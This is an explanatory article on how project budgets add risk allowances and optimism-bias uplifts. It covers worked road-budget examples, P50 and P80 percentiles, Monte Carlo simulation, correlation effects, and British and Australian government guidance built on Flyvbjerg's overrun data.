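# Risk allowances and optimism-bias uplifts in project budgets

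## What a project budget contains and where the two additions came from

A project budget is a forecast of what the work will cost, plus the money an organisation sets aside in case the forecast is too low. Estimators usually calculate this extra money in one of two ways. For a risk allowance, they list the things that might go wrong, estimate the probability and cost of each, and add a sum to cover them. For an optimism-bias uplift, they look at what similar projects cost in the end, find that the early estimates were too low on average, and raise the new estimate by a matching percentage. The two overlap, and the people who write budgeting rules disagree about whether a project needs both and how to combine them. Most of the explicit rules come from British public works.

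### The layers of a road budget

Suppose a road has a base estimate of £100 million. This is the expected price of the defined work: design, land, moving pipes and cables, earthworks and surfacing. It excludes any addition for risk or optimism, but it can include work that nobody has yet designed. In a guidebook for US state highway agencies from the National Academies Press, the base estimate contains "allowances", which are sums the agency intends to spend on items that the road will certainly need but whose details are still open. Junction lighting might be one such item.

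The next layer is the risk allowance. Suppose the project team's risk register, its list of identified risks, has three entries. There is a 40% chance of bad ground, which would cost £10 million; a 50% chance that a utility company moves its cables late, which would cost £6 million; and a 20% chance of an archaeological find, which would cost £5 million. Multiplying each cost by its probability gives £4 million, £3 million and £1 million. The allowance is the sum, £8 million, which brings the budget to £108 million.

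The second addition is the uplift. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg assembled cost records for finished roads. Based on his figures, a client who accepts an even chance of an overrun should add 15%, which is £15 million here. This money doesn't correspond to any entry in the register. It covers whatever made the earlier estimates too low, which might be forgotten work, vague early designs or optimistic prices. Adding both sums would bring the road to £123 million, but this may count some risks twice, since some of those earlier roads presumably overran because of bad ground and late cables, which the £8 million already covers.

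The top layer of the budget is a management reserve, say £5 million, which only someone senior to the project manager can release. AACE International's *Cost Engineering Terminology* (2024), the glossary of a professional association of cost engineers, gives the reserve's main purpose as discretionary spending outside the project's defined scope. If ministers decide that the road should have another junction, the reserve can pay for it. The same entry also allows the reserve to hold money for work inside the scope that management prefers not to fund as contingency, so the boundary between this layer and the ones below is not firm.

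### Being uncertain and being wrong on average

An estimator can be unsure what a road will cost without being biased. Suppose she prices a hundred roads at £100 million each. If they end up costing between £80 million and £120 million, with an average of £100 million, her estimates are uncertain but unbiased. If they cost between £100 million and £140 million, with an average of £120 million, the spread is the same, but her estimates are too low by £20 million on average. Adding £20 million to every estimate would correct the bias, though each road's cost would be just as hard to predict. Quoting a wider range around £100 million would not correct it, because the middle of the range would still be too low.

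The risk allowance mainly covers the spread of possible costs around the central estimate, and the uplift corrects a central estimate that is too low. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gave evidence that estimates are too low on average. After removing inflation, he reported average cost overruns of 20.4% for roads, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 44.7% for rail. He argued that if poor data and crude models caused the overruns, errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved. Instead, the averages were well above zero, and cost forecasts had not become more accurate over the 70 years for which he had data. He attributed the bias partly to honest optimism and partly to "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters knowingly understate costs to win approval. An uplift corrects for either cause because it is based on what past projects cost,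 whatever the reason their estimates were low.

The purposes of the two additions overlap, however. Most entries in a risk register can only increase a project's cost, so pricing them raises the middle of the cost range as well as describing its spread, as the £8 million did on the imagined road. The base estimate can also contribute to the overlap, because the National Academies Press guidebook sets it at the *most likely* cost of the known work. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Cost Estimating Guidance*, written for major British public projects, warns that projects are more likely to finish above the most likely value than below it. An estimator who honestly reports that value may therefore come out low on average without any optimism. Flyvbjerg's averages are good evidence that the estimates were too low, but weaker evidence of why.

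### Expected value, P50 and P80

The £8 million in the example is an expected value, the average of all possible costs weighted by their probabilities. It is what the client would pay per road, on average, over a long run of identical roads. An expected value need not be a cost that can occur. If the three risks are independent, they can combine in eight ways, from none happening (a 24% chance) to all three happening (a 4% chance, at a cost of £21 million), and none of these combinations costs £8 million.

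A percentile gives the chance that a sum will be enough. P50 is the cost with a 50% chance of not being exceeded, and P80 is the cost with an 80% chance. Across the eight combinations, £6 million is the smallest sum that suffices at least half the time, so it is the P50 of the risks. The P80 is £15 million.

An estimator can also find a percentile without imagining any events. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, the P90 of a road comes from lining up comparable roads from cheapest to dearest and choosing the one at the 90th percentile, which only one in ten exceeds. Flyvbjerg ranked overruns instead of total costs, using 172 finished roads. The two routes give quite different answers for the imagined road:

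| | From the three listed risks | From Flyvbjerg's finished roads |
|---|---|---|
| P50 | £106 million | £115 million |
| Expected value | £108 million | about £120 million |
| P80 | £115 million | £132 million |

The register is invented, so the size of the gap proves nothing, but the example shows why such a gap matters. Someone who has only the register would think a budget of £115 million had an 80% chance of being enough, while someone who has only the data on past roads would put the chance at 50% at most.

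In both columns the expected value is higher than the P50 because a few very expensive outcomes pull the average up. On Flyvbjerg's figures, a client who built a hundred such roads and set aside the P50 for each would run short by roughly £5 million a road, because savings on the cheaper roads would not fully cover the overruns on the expensive ones.

### What "contingency" means

Sources define these budget terms differently, especially "contingency." The National Academies Press guidebook defines it as the sum added to the base estimate for identified uncertainties and risks, which the agency expects to spend during development and construction. ASTM International, an American standards body, tried to standardize the terms for builders in its *Standard Classification for Allowance, Contingency, and Reserve Sums in Building Construction Estimating* (2016), an edition no longer in force.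 That edition defines contingency as a buffer for unintended departures from the planned work. Nobody intends to spend it, but the project manager may release it. An allowance is money for planned work, and a reserve is the client's money for changes to the project's requirements.

These two positions are closer than they look. Nobody expects to hit bad ground on any one road, but an agency that builds many roads and sets each contingency at the expected cost of its risks will spend about the sum of those contingencies. The difference still matters to a project manager, who will treat money the agency expects to spend differently from money she is supposed to hand back.

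In Britain, HM Treasury counts whatever remains of the optimism-bias uplift as part of contingency, along with the value of any risks still open. Neither of the American definitions mentions an uplift. A British official and an American highway engineer who both report a contingency of £20 million may therefore have set the money aside for different things. The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses "contingency" for the budget that covers the government's risks and "management reserve" for the budget that covers the contractor's. This management reserve is quite different from the fund a client keeps in case it changes its mind.

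The word "allowance" can also be confusing. In the American documents, an allowance is part of the base estimate and pays for work that will certainly happen. A *risk* allowance pays for events that may not happen, and corresponds to what the ASTM standard calls contingency.

### Approving a project and funding it

Whether a project is worth doing and how much money to set aside for it are separate decisions, and both use a cost figure. British business cases cover the first in the economic case and the second in the financial case, and the figures in the two differ even before any allowance for risk is added. HM Treasury requires the economic case to exclude general inflation, give less weight to later costs and benefits, and count effects on the whole of society, such as pollution. The financial case records the cash that public bodies will pay and receive, including inflation.

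The right provision for risk can also depend on what the figure is for. A government that approves many projects mostly wants a figure that is neither too high nor too low on average when it decides whether the road is worth building. UK government research on forecasting from past projects therefore suggests the mean as a possible central case for economic appraisal, with a higher percentile to test whether the project would still be worthwhile if things went badly. If the imagined road brings benefits worth £125 million, it passes at the expected cost of about £120 million and fails at the P80 of £132 million. Someone who must fund this one road, with no other budget to fall back on, has good reason to care more about the £132 million. Approving the road on the lower figure is consistent with arranging access to the higher one.

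Funding bodies sometimes make the larger provision in the economic appraisal rather than in the cash budget. Under the 2003 *Flood and Coastal Defence Project Appraisal Guidance* from Defra, the British environment department, officials weighing a scheme's costs against its benefits at the detailed design stage started with a 30% uplift. The uplift replaced contingency in the appraisal but was not part of the sum Defra approved. That sum included an ordinary contingency, generally no more than 20% of the cost eligible for grant, or the 50% confidence limit where the authority had done a full risk analysis. A flood wall with a base estimate of £100 million might therefore need benefits that justified a cost of £130 million, but receive approval for £120 million or less. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* also treats the two separately. For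 a project that begins at £100 million, it puts a cost of £110 million in the economic case and a contingency of £36 million in the financial case.

### From flat percentages to past results

The older custom, which is still in use, is to add a flat percentage. On the imagined road, a 10% rule adds £10 million whether the engineers have drilled fifty boreholes or none. The National Academies Press guidebook describes both predetermined percentages and risk assessment as standard practice among US state highway agencies, although some agencies base their percentages on the records of similar past projects. FEMA, the US disaster agency, recommends a contingency of 1% to 5% in project applications, or up to 7% for historic properties, and asks for a cost analysis from anyone who wants more.

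Britain also had a hidden provision for optimism in its discount rate, the yearly percentage by which government appraisers mark down later costs and benefits. Part of the 6% rate was meant to offset overoptimistic forecasts, but it did this poorly. Construction costs come early, when discounting has little effect. The higher rate mainly reduced the value of distant benefits, which could lead appraisers to reject a road but did not correct its construction estimate.

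In January 2003 the minister responsible for public spending announced a new edition of the Green Book that separated the two (Boateng 2003). The discount rate fell to 3.5%, and appraisers had to adjust for optimism explicitly. By Defra's calculation, the new rate alone raised the present value of a benefit of £1,000 a year for 50 years from £16,800 to £24,700. Under HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, departments were to base their adjustments to costs, benefits and durations on data from past projects. Departments without such data could use a table of percentages from a consultants' study. Most new roads counted as standard civil engineering, for which the adjustment to capital cost began at 44% and could fall to 3% as the project team dealt with the known causes of overruns. The imagined road would have started at £144 million.

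The Department for Transport commissioned its own figures from Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) brought reference class forecasting, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, into British transport appraisal. The forecaster compares a project with similar finished ones and bases the forecast on how they turned out, rather than predicting the events that will affect the project. For roads, this produced the uplifts of 15% at P50 and 32% at P80, well below the Treasury's 44%. The difference is partly because the Treasury's figure applied to an outline business case, while Flyvbjerg's applied to the later decision to build, when the design is further along and less remains to be discovered.

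The first recorded use of the new uplifts came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh for the Scottish Parliament. According to Flyvbjerg, the promoter had added £64 million for contingency and optimism bias together to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Arup removed this addition and applied the rail uplifts to the base cost alone, which gave £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. Arup judged the promoter's total to be optimistic.

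## How a risk allowance is calculated

The £8 million allowance on the imagined road came from three probabilities and three costs. On a real project, the team usually produces such numbers through a quantified risk assessment. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) describes four steps, in which the team lists the risks, works out what each would cost, estimates how likely each one is, and combines the results into a distribution of total cost. That edition, since updated, required an assessment for any transport project with a base cost above £5 million in 2010 prices.

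### Filling in the register

Teams often compile the risk register in a workshop. The department suggests inviting the people who will manage, design and operate the road, along with insurance specialists, lawyers and negotiators. The team records who owns each risk. If the project has insured against a risk, the premium goes into the base estimate. The register should cover at least delays and unexpected price rises. It can leave out wars and natural disasters, because the Treasury's discount rate already accounts for catastrophes. The allowance also excludes major changes to the road's purpose, because the department would want a new appraisal if one occurred.

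The cost of a risk includes its knock-on effects. If a plot of land becomes available late, the team may have to study other sites, go to court, break commitments to contractors and buy materials after prices have risen. The department wants costs and probabilities to come from similar finished schemes wherever possible, but records of those schemes are often missing or sparse, so most of the numbers in a register are based on judgement.

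The order of the questions can affect the ranges people give. People who start from the figure in the estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring, so their ranges are too narrow. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Supplementary Guidance Note 3A* (2023), written for road and rail projects that seek federal money, has a procedure to counter this. The facilitator asks for the worst outcome anyone could explain, then the best. The facilitator then asks for a bad outcome that one project in ten might meet, an equally rare good outcome, and finally the most likely value. The team discards the first two answers, which are used only to get people thinking further from the estimate. The Commonwealth recommends a group of five to twelve, including outsiders and preferably without a senior manager to whom everyone else will defer.

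The team also has to decide whether to price a risk as it stands before or after mitigation. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority uses the probability and cost that remain after mitigation, and adds the cost of the mitigation. If a risk is very likely, it advises including the full cost, as though the event had already happened, and recording the chance of avoiding it as a possible saving.

### Multiplying and adding

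The simplest way to combine the entries is the one that gave the £8 million:

Risk allowance = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + … + (pₙ × cₙ)

Here p is the probability that a risk happens and c is its average cost if it does. A hypothetical project in the Commonwealth of Australia's *Guidance Note 3B* (2023) has a base estimate of A$9.67 million and five risks, known only by letters. Its estimators give each risk a low, a most likely and a high cost, where the low and high figures each have a one-in-twenty chance of being passed. They then take a weighted average:

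c = (3 × low + 10 × most likely + 3 × high) ÷ 16

For Risk A, this is (3 × 40,000 + 10 × 50,000 + 3 × 75,000) ÷ 16, or about A$52,800. Risk A has a 25% probability, so it contributes about A$13,200 to the allowance.

| Risk | Probability | Low (A$) | Most likely (A$) | High (A$) | Average if it happens (A$) | Expected value (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 40,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 52,813 | 13,203 |
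| B | 30% | 72,000 | 87,000 | 116,000 | 89,625 | 26,888 |
| C | 15% | 75,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 | 106,563 | 15,984 |
| D | 50% | 220,000 | 440,000 | 880,000 | 481,250 | 240,625 |
| E | 20% | 125,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 154,688 | 30,938 |
| Total | | | | | | 327,638 |

Risk D contributes nearly three quarters of the A$327,638 allowance. If it doesn't happen, the allowance will almost always be more than enough for the other four risks, but if it does, the money will usually run out, because Risk D alone costs A$481,250 on average.

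Expected values work well when a project has many small, independent risks, because money set aside for the ones that don't happen can pay for the ones that do, but they work badly for one large risk. The Commonwealth of Australia gives the example of an event with a 20% chance of costing A$100 million. The expected value is A$20 million, which is A$80 million short if the event happens and unnecessary if it doesn't. The Commonwealth would leave such an event out of the general contingency and arrange separate funding, with an agreed trigger for releasing it. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority also handles "show-stopper" risks separately, because if one occurred, the government would have to reconsider the whole project with or without a contingency fund.

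### Simulating the total

The expected value is a single number, but a client who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget needs the whole distribution of possible costs. Three risks with fixed costs have only eight combinations, which can all be listed. Five risks have 32, and if each cost can fall anywhere in a range, there are too many outcomes to list.

Estimators therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the list with a large random sample. In each run, the software randomly selects which risks happen, using the probabilities in the register. If Risk D happens, the software draws its cost from a distribution that fits the low, most likely and high figures. It also draws a cost for each uncertain part of the base estimate, such as earthworks, and adds everything up to get one possible total. If the five Australian risks are independent, about 18% of runs include none of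 them and roughly one in 900 includes all five.

After several thousand runs, the software sorts the totals from lowest to highest. The P80 is the total that 80% of the runs did not exceed. The Commonwealth considers 5,000 to 10,000 runs enough for most transport projects. With 10,000 runs, the share below a given cost should be within about one percentage point of the share that an unlimited number of runs would give.

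Analysts usually plot the result as a cumulative curve, also called an S-curve, with cost along the bottom and probability up the side. The curve works in both directions. A client with a fixed budget finds it on the cost axis and reads off the chance that it will be enough. A client who wants a particular level of confidence starts from the probability axis and reads off the budget. The Department for Transport illustrates this with a small scheme that has a base cost of £280,000:

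| Budget | Added to the base cost | Chance of being enough |
|---|---|---|
| £280,000 (base cost) | nothing | 12% |
| £312,000 (P50) | £32,000 | 50% |
| £320,000 (mean) | £40,000 | between 50% and 80% |
| £348,000 (P80) | £68,000 | 80% |

The chance that the cost will fall between two points on the curve is the difference between their probabilities, so this scheme has a 30% chance of costing between £312,000 and £348,000. Each extra percentage point of confidence also costs more towards the top of the curve. The first £32,000 raises the chance of success by 38 percentage points, but the next £36,000 raises it by only 30. To see how much the worst fifth of outcomes would cost, the client has to look at the curve above the P80.

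The department uses the mean, £320,000, in the economic appraisal. It suggests the project might hold contingency up to the mean while a higher level of the organisation holds the additional amount needed to reach the P80.

### Why the most likely costs add up to too little

A base cost with only a 12% chance of being enough is not necessarily the result of optimism. It contains no money for risks, and the department says base costs are usually built from the most likely quantities and prices, which can also make the total too low.

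Suppose a road consists of ten items, each with a most likely cost of £10 million. If all goes well, an item might cost £9 million, and if all goes badly, £14 million. Costs are often lopsided like this, because there are more ways for work to become dearer than cheaper. If the probability rises in a straight line from £9 million to a peak at £10 million and then falls in a straight line to £14 million, the average is a third of the sum of the three figures:

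(9 + 10 + 14) ÷ 3 = £11 million

The most likely costs add up to £100 million, but the road will cost £110 million on average. Each item has a 20% chance of costing £10 million or less. For the whole road to cost £100 million or less, savings on some items would have to offset the overruns on all the others, and the chance of this is below 1% if the items' costs are independent. The estimator was right about each item but wrong to add the most likely values. Averages add up to the average of the total, but most likely values do not generally add up to the most likely total. The Commonwealth of Australia calls the belief that they do one of the most widespread misconceptions about risk models.

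The hypothetical project with five lettered risks has the same feature. The most likely costs of its 13 base items add up to A$9.67 million, while their average costs add up to A$9.82 million. The difference is about A$147,000, or 1.5%, and excludes the five risks. Most of it comes from the bridges, which might cost A$826,000 more than their most likely figure but only A$329,000 less.

The more lopsided the real ranges are, the more of a typical overrun this explains. Flyvbjerg found an average overrun of about 20% on roads. For skewed costs to explain all of that, a typical item with a most likely cost of £10 million would need a range of about £9 million to £17 million. Some items are that uncertain, but it would be surprising if they all were, so skewed costs plausibly cause part of the overrun but probably not all of it. Replacing each most likely cost with the average cost corrects for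 the skew, and a simulation does this automatically if the ranges are realistic.

Percentiles can't simply be added either. Each of the ten items has a P80 of £12 million, and these sum to £120 million. If the items' costs are independent, £113 million gives an 80% chance of covering the total, because the costs are unlikely to all be high at once. The P80 of the total would be £120 million only if the costs all rose and fell together.

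### Costs that rise together

Most projects fall between those two cases. If a construction boom pushes up the price of concrete, it will probably push up the prices of steel and excavator hire too. The correlation coefficient measures this tendency. It is 0 for two costs with no tendency to move together and 1 for two that move exactly together.

Correlation has no effect on the average total, but it can greatly increase the spread. For n items that all have the same standard deviation σ (a measure of how far costs typically fall from their average) and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is:

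σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Take twenty items with a standard deviation of £1.5 million each. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of £6.7 million. With a correlation of 0.3, it is £17.4 million. On a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the P80 is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean:

| Correlation between items | Standard deviation of the total | P80 margin above the mean |
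|---|---|---|
| 0 | £6.7 million | £5.6 million |
| 0.3 | £17.4 million | £14.6 million |
| 1 | £30.0 million | £25.2 million |

A modest correlation has a large effect here because twenty items form 190 pairs, and each pair adds a little to the spread. An analyst who ignored a correlation of 0.3 would set aside £5.6 million and report an 80% chance that it would be enough, when the real chance would be about 63%.

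Splitting the estimate into more lines makes this error worse. The Commonwealth compares a A$1 billion project divided into ten independent items with the same project divided into a hundred, where every item could cost 10% less or 15% more than its most likely value. Under the normal approximation, the P90 is about A$21 million above the mean with ten items but only A$7 million above it with a hundred, because more of the overruns are assumed to be offset by savings on other items. A very detailed simulation can therefore look more careful than a simple one and still produce a contingency that is much too small.

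An analyst could enter a correlation for every pair of items, but the Commonwealth prefers to model the causes that items share. Fifty items have 1,225 pairs and a thousand have 499,500, and few people can say whether the correlation between drainage and fencing is 0.2 or 0.4. The team identifies about twenty "risk factors" at most, such as labour productivity or the quantity of concrete, and applies each one to every cost it affects, so the costs move together without anyone having to guess a coefficient. If a run draws a concrete quantity 10% higher and a price 5% higher, all the concrete costs in that run rise by 15.5%.

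Where this isn't practical, the Commonwealth suggests running the model once with no correlation and once with full correlation. In its example, a project of roughly A$1 billion, the two results differ very little at P50 but by A$124 million at P90. The team then has to argue for a figure between the two. This is still a judgement, but people find a sum of money easier to discuss than a coefficient.

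The Infrastructure and Projects Authority describes an organisation that gave up on simulation for this reason. It was planning to decommission nuclear reactors across the UK and had little data on how the risks were correlated. Its Monte Carlo analysis gave a much lower figure than people expected. The organisation instead chose ten to fifteen major risks, wrote mild, moderate and severe scenarios around them, and re-estimated the cost of each scenario, including how delays would affect one another. The Authority considers the resulting range more credible. However, the simulation was compared with people's expectations rather than a final cost, so the case is evidence of a problem with the simulation but doesn't show that the new range is accurate.

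### Other mistakes in the model

Many modelling errors are hard to notice because the finished curve still looks reasonable. One is to simulate the uncertainty in the base estimate separately from the risk events, then add the two P90s. As with the ten road items, the sum is generally not the P90 of the total, so the Commonwealth of Australia requires a single simulation of both. The client can divide up the contingency afterwards.

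The software can also extend a range further than the team intended. Suppose the team gives a cost of 50 as its one-in-ten good outcome, 100 as the most likely and 200 as its one-in-ten bad outcome. One common type of distribution extends beyond 50 and 200 to cover the tenth of outcomes at each end, so it runs from −2.6 to 267. Unless the analyst cuts off the negative part, some runs will include work with a negative cost.

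The exact shape of each distribution rarely matters between P10 and P90, and neither does the number of runs once there are several thousand. The Commonwealth warns against treating a stable result as a reliable one. When an estimate is badly wrong, the cause is more likely to be a range that was too narrow, a correlation left out or a major risk the team overlooked than too few runs, which is almost never the cause.

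### When a simpler method is enough

Australia requires a probabilistic estimate for any project that seeks federal funding and has an expected outturn cost above A$25 million, including contingency. Below that, it accepts deterministic methods, which produce approximate P50 and P90 figures without a simulation. It doesn't consider these methods an adequate substitute for probabilistic ones on larger or very uncertain projects.

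Its preferred deterministic method is the one behind the table of five risks. The estimator adds the average costs of the base items to the expected values of the risks and treats the total, A$10.15 million, as the P50. She then calculates the total's standard deviation, A$465,000, and adds 1.28 times that amount to the P50 to get a P90 of A$10.74 million. The method assumes that the items are independent and that the total follows a symmetrical bell curve, so it cannot reproduce the gap between the P50 and the mean in the British example.

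The worked figures also understate the spread because they include the uncertainty about how much Risk D would cost, but not about whether it will happen. Including both for all five risks raises the standard deviation to about A$508,000 and the P90 by about A$55,000. That is small for a A$10 million project, but the error would grow if the register held more large risks.

For projects at an early stage, the Commonwealth also offers a scoring table. The estimator rates six aspects of the project, such as how well its scope is defined and the quality of site investigations, and each rating carries a percentage. In the road example, the percentages add up to a P90 contingency of 35%, and the P50 contingency is 40% of that, or 14%. In the rail example, the P90 is 53% and the P50 is 32%. The percentages came from a consultancy's experience and research, and the Commonwealth tells agencies to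 test them against their own projects before relying on them.

The Infrastructure and Projects Authority puts more weight on the quality of the data than on the size of the project. It favours deterministic methods early in a project's life and advises against Monte Carlo simulation for novel or complex projects at that stage, because a precise-looking curve based on little data can create false confidence. An Australian agency planning an A$2 billion tunnel would need a probabilistic estimate at the concept stage, while a British agency might do better with a few scenarios. The British advice seems sounder for a project unlike anything built before. For an ordinary road, a threshold based on size is easier to enforce and stops a team from avoiding the analysis by claiming that its data are too poor.

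### What the calculation leaves out

A simulation treats any risk missing from the register as having zero probability. If the Australian team had forgotten Risk D, its largest risk, the allowance would have fallen from about A$328,000 to A$87,000, and the standard deviation of the combined cost of the risks would have fallen from about A$297,000 to A$88,000. The curve would have been steeper, making the estimate look more certain despite the omission.

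Some causes of overruns are difficult to list. AACE International uses the term systemic risk for cost growth that comes from the state of the project and its organisation, such as a vague scope, an inexperienced team or a habit of low estimates. The Commonwealth of Australia notes that these risks tend to dominate at the earliest stages, and that their effect on individual lines of an estimate is very difficult to work out. Participants in a risk workshop can price a specific event such as a late cable diversion, but they will struggle to price the effect of their own inexperience.

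The allowance will also be wrong if the numbers are biased. If the team listed all five risks but gave each one half its true probability, the allowance would be half what it should be, and more runs would not reveal the error. The Department for Transport warns that all four steps are open to bias and advises large schemes to consider a fully independent review. Many of the people in the workshop want the project to go ahead, which gives them a reason to play down its risks. Bias can also make the allowance too high. Engineers who expect to bid for the construction work may be reluctant to admit that a quantity could fall, because the client could use this against them when negotiating the price.

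Outside reviewers and careful questioning can reduce these errors, but how well finished assessments have predicted real overruns is a separate question. The department expects projects to rely more on their own risk assessments as designs mature and estimators improve. It still sees a need for some uplift based on other projects, even when a team has identified its risks well.

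## How an optimism-bias uplift is calculated

An uplift comes from the records of finished projects. For each one, analysts remove inflation and compare the final cost with an early estimate:

Overrun = (final cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost

If engineers estimate a road at £100 million and it costs £125 million, the overrun is 25%. British appraisers have turned such overruns into uplifts in two ways. One is to average the overruns for each type of project, then reduce the average when a team shows that it has dealt with the usual causes. The other is reference class forecasting, which keeps the whole range of past overruns and lets the client choose a point on it.

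### Averages from fifty public projects

The Treasury's percentages came from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). The engineering consultancy started with 80 projects from the previous 20 years and found usable records for 50, including prisons, hospitals, the Thames Barrier and an extension of the London Underground. Each had cost more than £40 million in 2001 prices. The consultants sorted them into six types, and counted a building or civil engineering project as non-standard if it was innovative, unique or unusually difficult to build. Eleven of the 50 were privately financed. The other 39 supplied most of the evidence for the uplifts:

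| Project type | Traditionally procured projects | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 14 | 2% | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 7 | 4% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3 | 3% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | 6% | 66% |
| Equipment and development | 1 | 10% | 200% |
| Outsourcing (operating cost) | 1 | 0% | 41% |

The upper bounds equal or nearly equal the average overruns on these projects, which the consultants measured against an early business case. The upper bounds are meant for a project with a poorly defined scope and no effective risk management. The lower bounds are levels to aim for by the time the client signs the main contract. Neither bound is a limit, so a project can overrun by more than its upper bound.

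To get from one bound towards the other, an appraiser uses a list of contributory factors. Mott MacDonald had people who knew each project divide its overrun among possible causes, such as disputes with contractors or an inadequate business case, so that the shares came to 100%. The appraiser gives each cause a mitigation factor between 0 (the team has done nothing about it) and 1 (the team has dealt with it fully), and calculates:

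Uplift = upper bound × (1 − sum of each share × its mitigation factor)

The consultants' example is a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million and an upper bound of 51%:

| Cause of past overruns | Share of overrun | Mitigation factor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 0.4 | 9.2% |
| Poor project intelligence | 6% | 1.0 | 6% |
| Poor contractor capabilities | 5% | 1.0 | 5% |
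| Design complexity | 3% | 1.0 | 3% |
| Site characteristics | 1% | 1.0 | 1% |
| Total | | | 24.2% |

The uplift falls by about a quarter, from 51% to 39%, and the forecast falls from £151 million to £139 million. The mitigation work costs £0.9 million, which brings the total to about £140 million.

The arithmetic is simple, but the shares are weak evidence of how much a particular precaution would save, because they record what people thought had caused past overruns. In the example, the client removes the whole 5% for poor contractors, at no cost, by considering only firms that have built something similar. But clients may well have done the same for some of the earlier hospitals that overran.

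The samples are also very small. The 44% uplift for ordinary roads comes from three roads, and Mott MacDonald acknowledged that one project with a major environmental problem strongly influenced the figure. The 200% uplift for equipment and development, which British transport appraisers later applied to IT systems, comes from one traditionally procured project, a ship lift at the Faslane naval base.

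Larger datasets gave lower averages. A Treasury unit found an average overrun of 12% across 807 construction projects in 1994–95, and the overrun averaged 19% for 283 projects in the government's published spending estimates. Across all of Mott MacDonald's projects, the average was 38% but the median was 19%. The consultants could not fully reconcile these results. They deliberately chose high starting percentages and expected well-run projects to bring them down, so the 44% is better understood as a starting point than as a forecast for an ordinary road.

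### Reading an uplift from a distribution

Reference class forecasting has three steps. The forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, calculates and ranks their overruns, and decides where the new project belongs in that ranking. Unless there is good evidence that the project is unusual, the forecaster treats it as a typical member of the group. The uplift is the overrun that only an acceptable share of the group exceeded.

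Suppose ten finished roads had these overruns, from lowest to highest:

−5%, 0%, 5%, 8%, 12%, 18%, 25%, 30%, 45%, 92%

The uplift can be read from the cost overruns of ten past roads, ranked from lowest to highest. A client who accepts a 50% chance of exceeding the budget uses the fifth figure, 12%, because half the roads overran by 12% or less. A client who accepts only a 20% chance uses the eighth, 30%. If a new road has a base estimate of £100 million, the first client budgets £112 million and the second £130 million.

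Flyvbjerg did this in 2004 with 252 projects from Europe and North America. He had 172 roads, 128 of them British, but only 46 railways and 34 bridges and tunnels, with three and four British examples respectively. He measured each overrun from the decision to build, and got these uplifts:

| Accepted chance of an overrun | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
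| 40% | 24% | 45% | 26% |
| 30% | 27% | 51% | 34% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | 83% |

A metro line with an estimated cost of £300 million would therefore need £420 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £471 million for an 80% chance. (The 2004 guidance prints £504 million for the second figure, which is what the 68% uplift in the bottom row would give.)

These figures may be too low. Flyvbjerg could only include projects with available cost records, and he suspected that managers of badly overrun projects were less willing to release theirs. Managers who replied could also choose the estimate that made their project look best. He did not adjust the uplifts because he had no data to calculate a correction, and one based on judgement could have brought back the optimism he was trying to remove. He also did not know how much contingency the original budgets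 contained, which matters when an estimator combines an uplift with a risk allowance.

### Correcting bias and buying protection

An uplift equal to the average overrun corrects the bias in a set of estimates but does not allow for their spread. An uplift at P80 corrects the bias and adds a margin for the chance that a particular project will overrun by more than average.

Flyvbjerg's average overruns, which come from a slightly different set of projects, give a rough idea of how much of each P80 uplift does which job:

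| | Average overrun (corrects bias) | Further margin to reach P80 | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 12% | 32% |
| Rail | 45% | 12% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 21% | 55% |

Rail and bridges have almost the same P80 uplift, but for different reasons. Rail estimates fell further below actual costs on average, while bridge and tunnel costs were harder to predict. Better forecasts of the average cost would remove most of the rail uplift, but a bridge client would still need a large margin.

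A client who budgets £132 million for each of a hundred roads estimated at £100 million should expect to have about £1.2 billion left over, or £12 million per road. That client hardly needs the extra protection against overruns, but it may be worth having for a town that builds only one road.

The 2004 guidance treats the average overrun and the P50 uplift as equal, which is true only if overruns are spread symmetrically. On the ten invented roads, the P50 is 12% but the average is 23%, because one road overran by 92%. If that road had overrun by 192%, the average would rise to 33%, while the P50 and P80 would not change. A client who funds all ten roads has to pay for the worst one, so the average is the right figure for that client, even though a single project can change it a lot.

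### Uplifts by stage

The 2004 uplifts applied only at the decision to build. Flyvbjerg had no comparable data for earlier stages and told planners to raise the uplifts by judgement. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gave separate uplifts for the three business cases that a large British project goes through. The strategic outline case sets out why the project is needed, the outline case compares the options and picks one, and the full case supports the final decision to build. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects, whose database included Flyvbjerg's, calculated the uplifts using data on 977 roads, 355 railways, 117 bridges and tunnels, and more than 5,000 IT projects, as well as buildings. It measured overruns against the base cost, without any provision for risk.

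| | Strategic outline case | Outline case | Full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| British roads: mean | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| British roads: P50 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| British roads: P80 | 98% | 54% | 37% |
| Rail, all countries: mean | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Rail, all countries: P50 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Rail, all countries: P80 | 121% | 77% | 60% |

The Department for Transport has replaced its May 2024 guidance on scheme costs, so appraisers should take uplift percentages from the latest edition rather than from the 2020 study.

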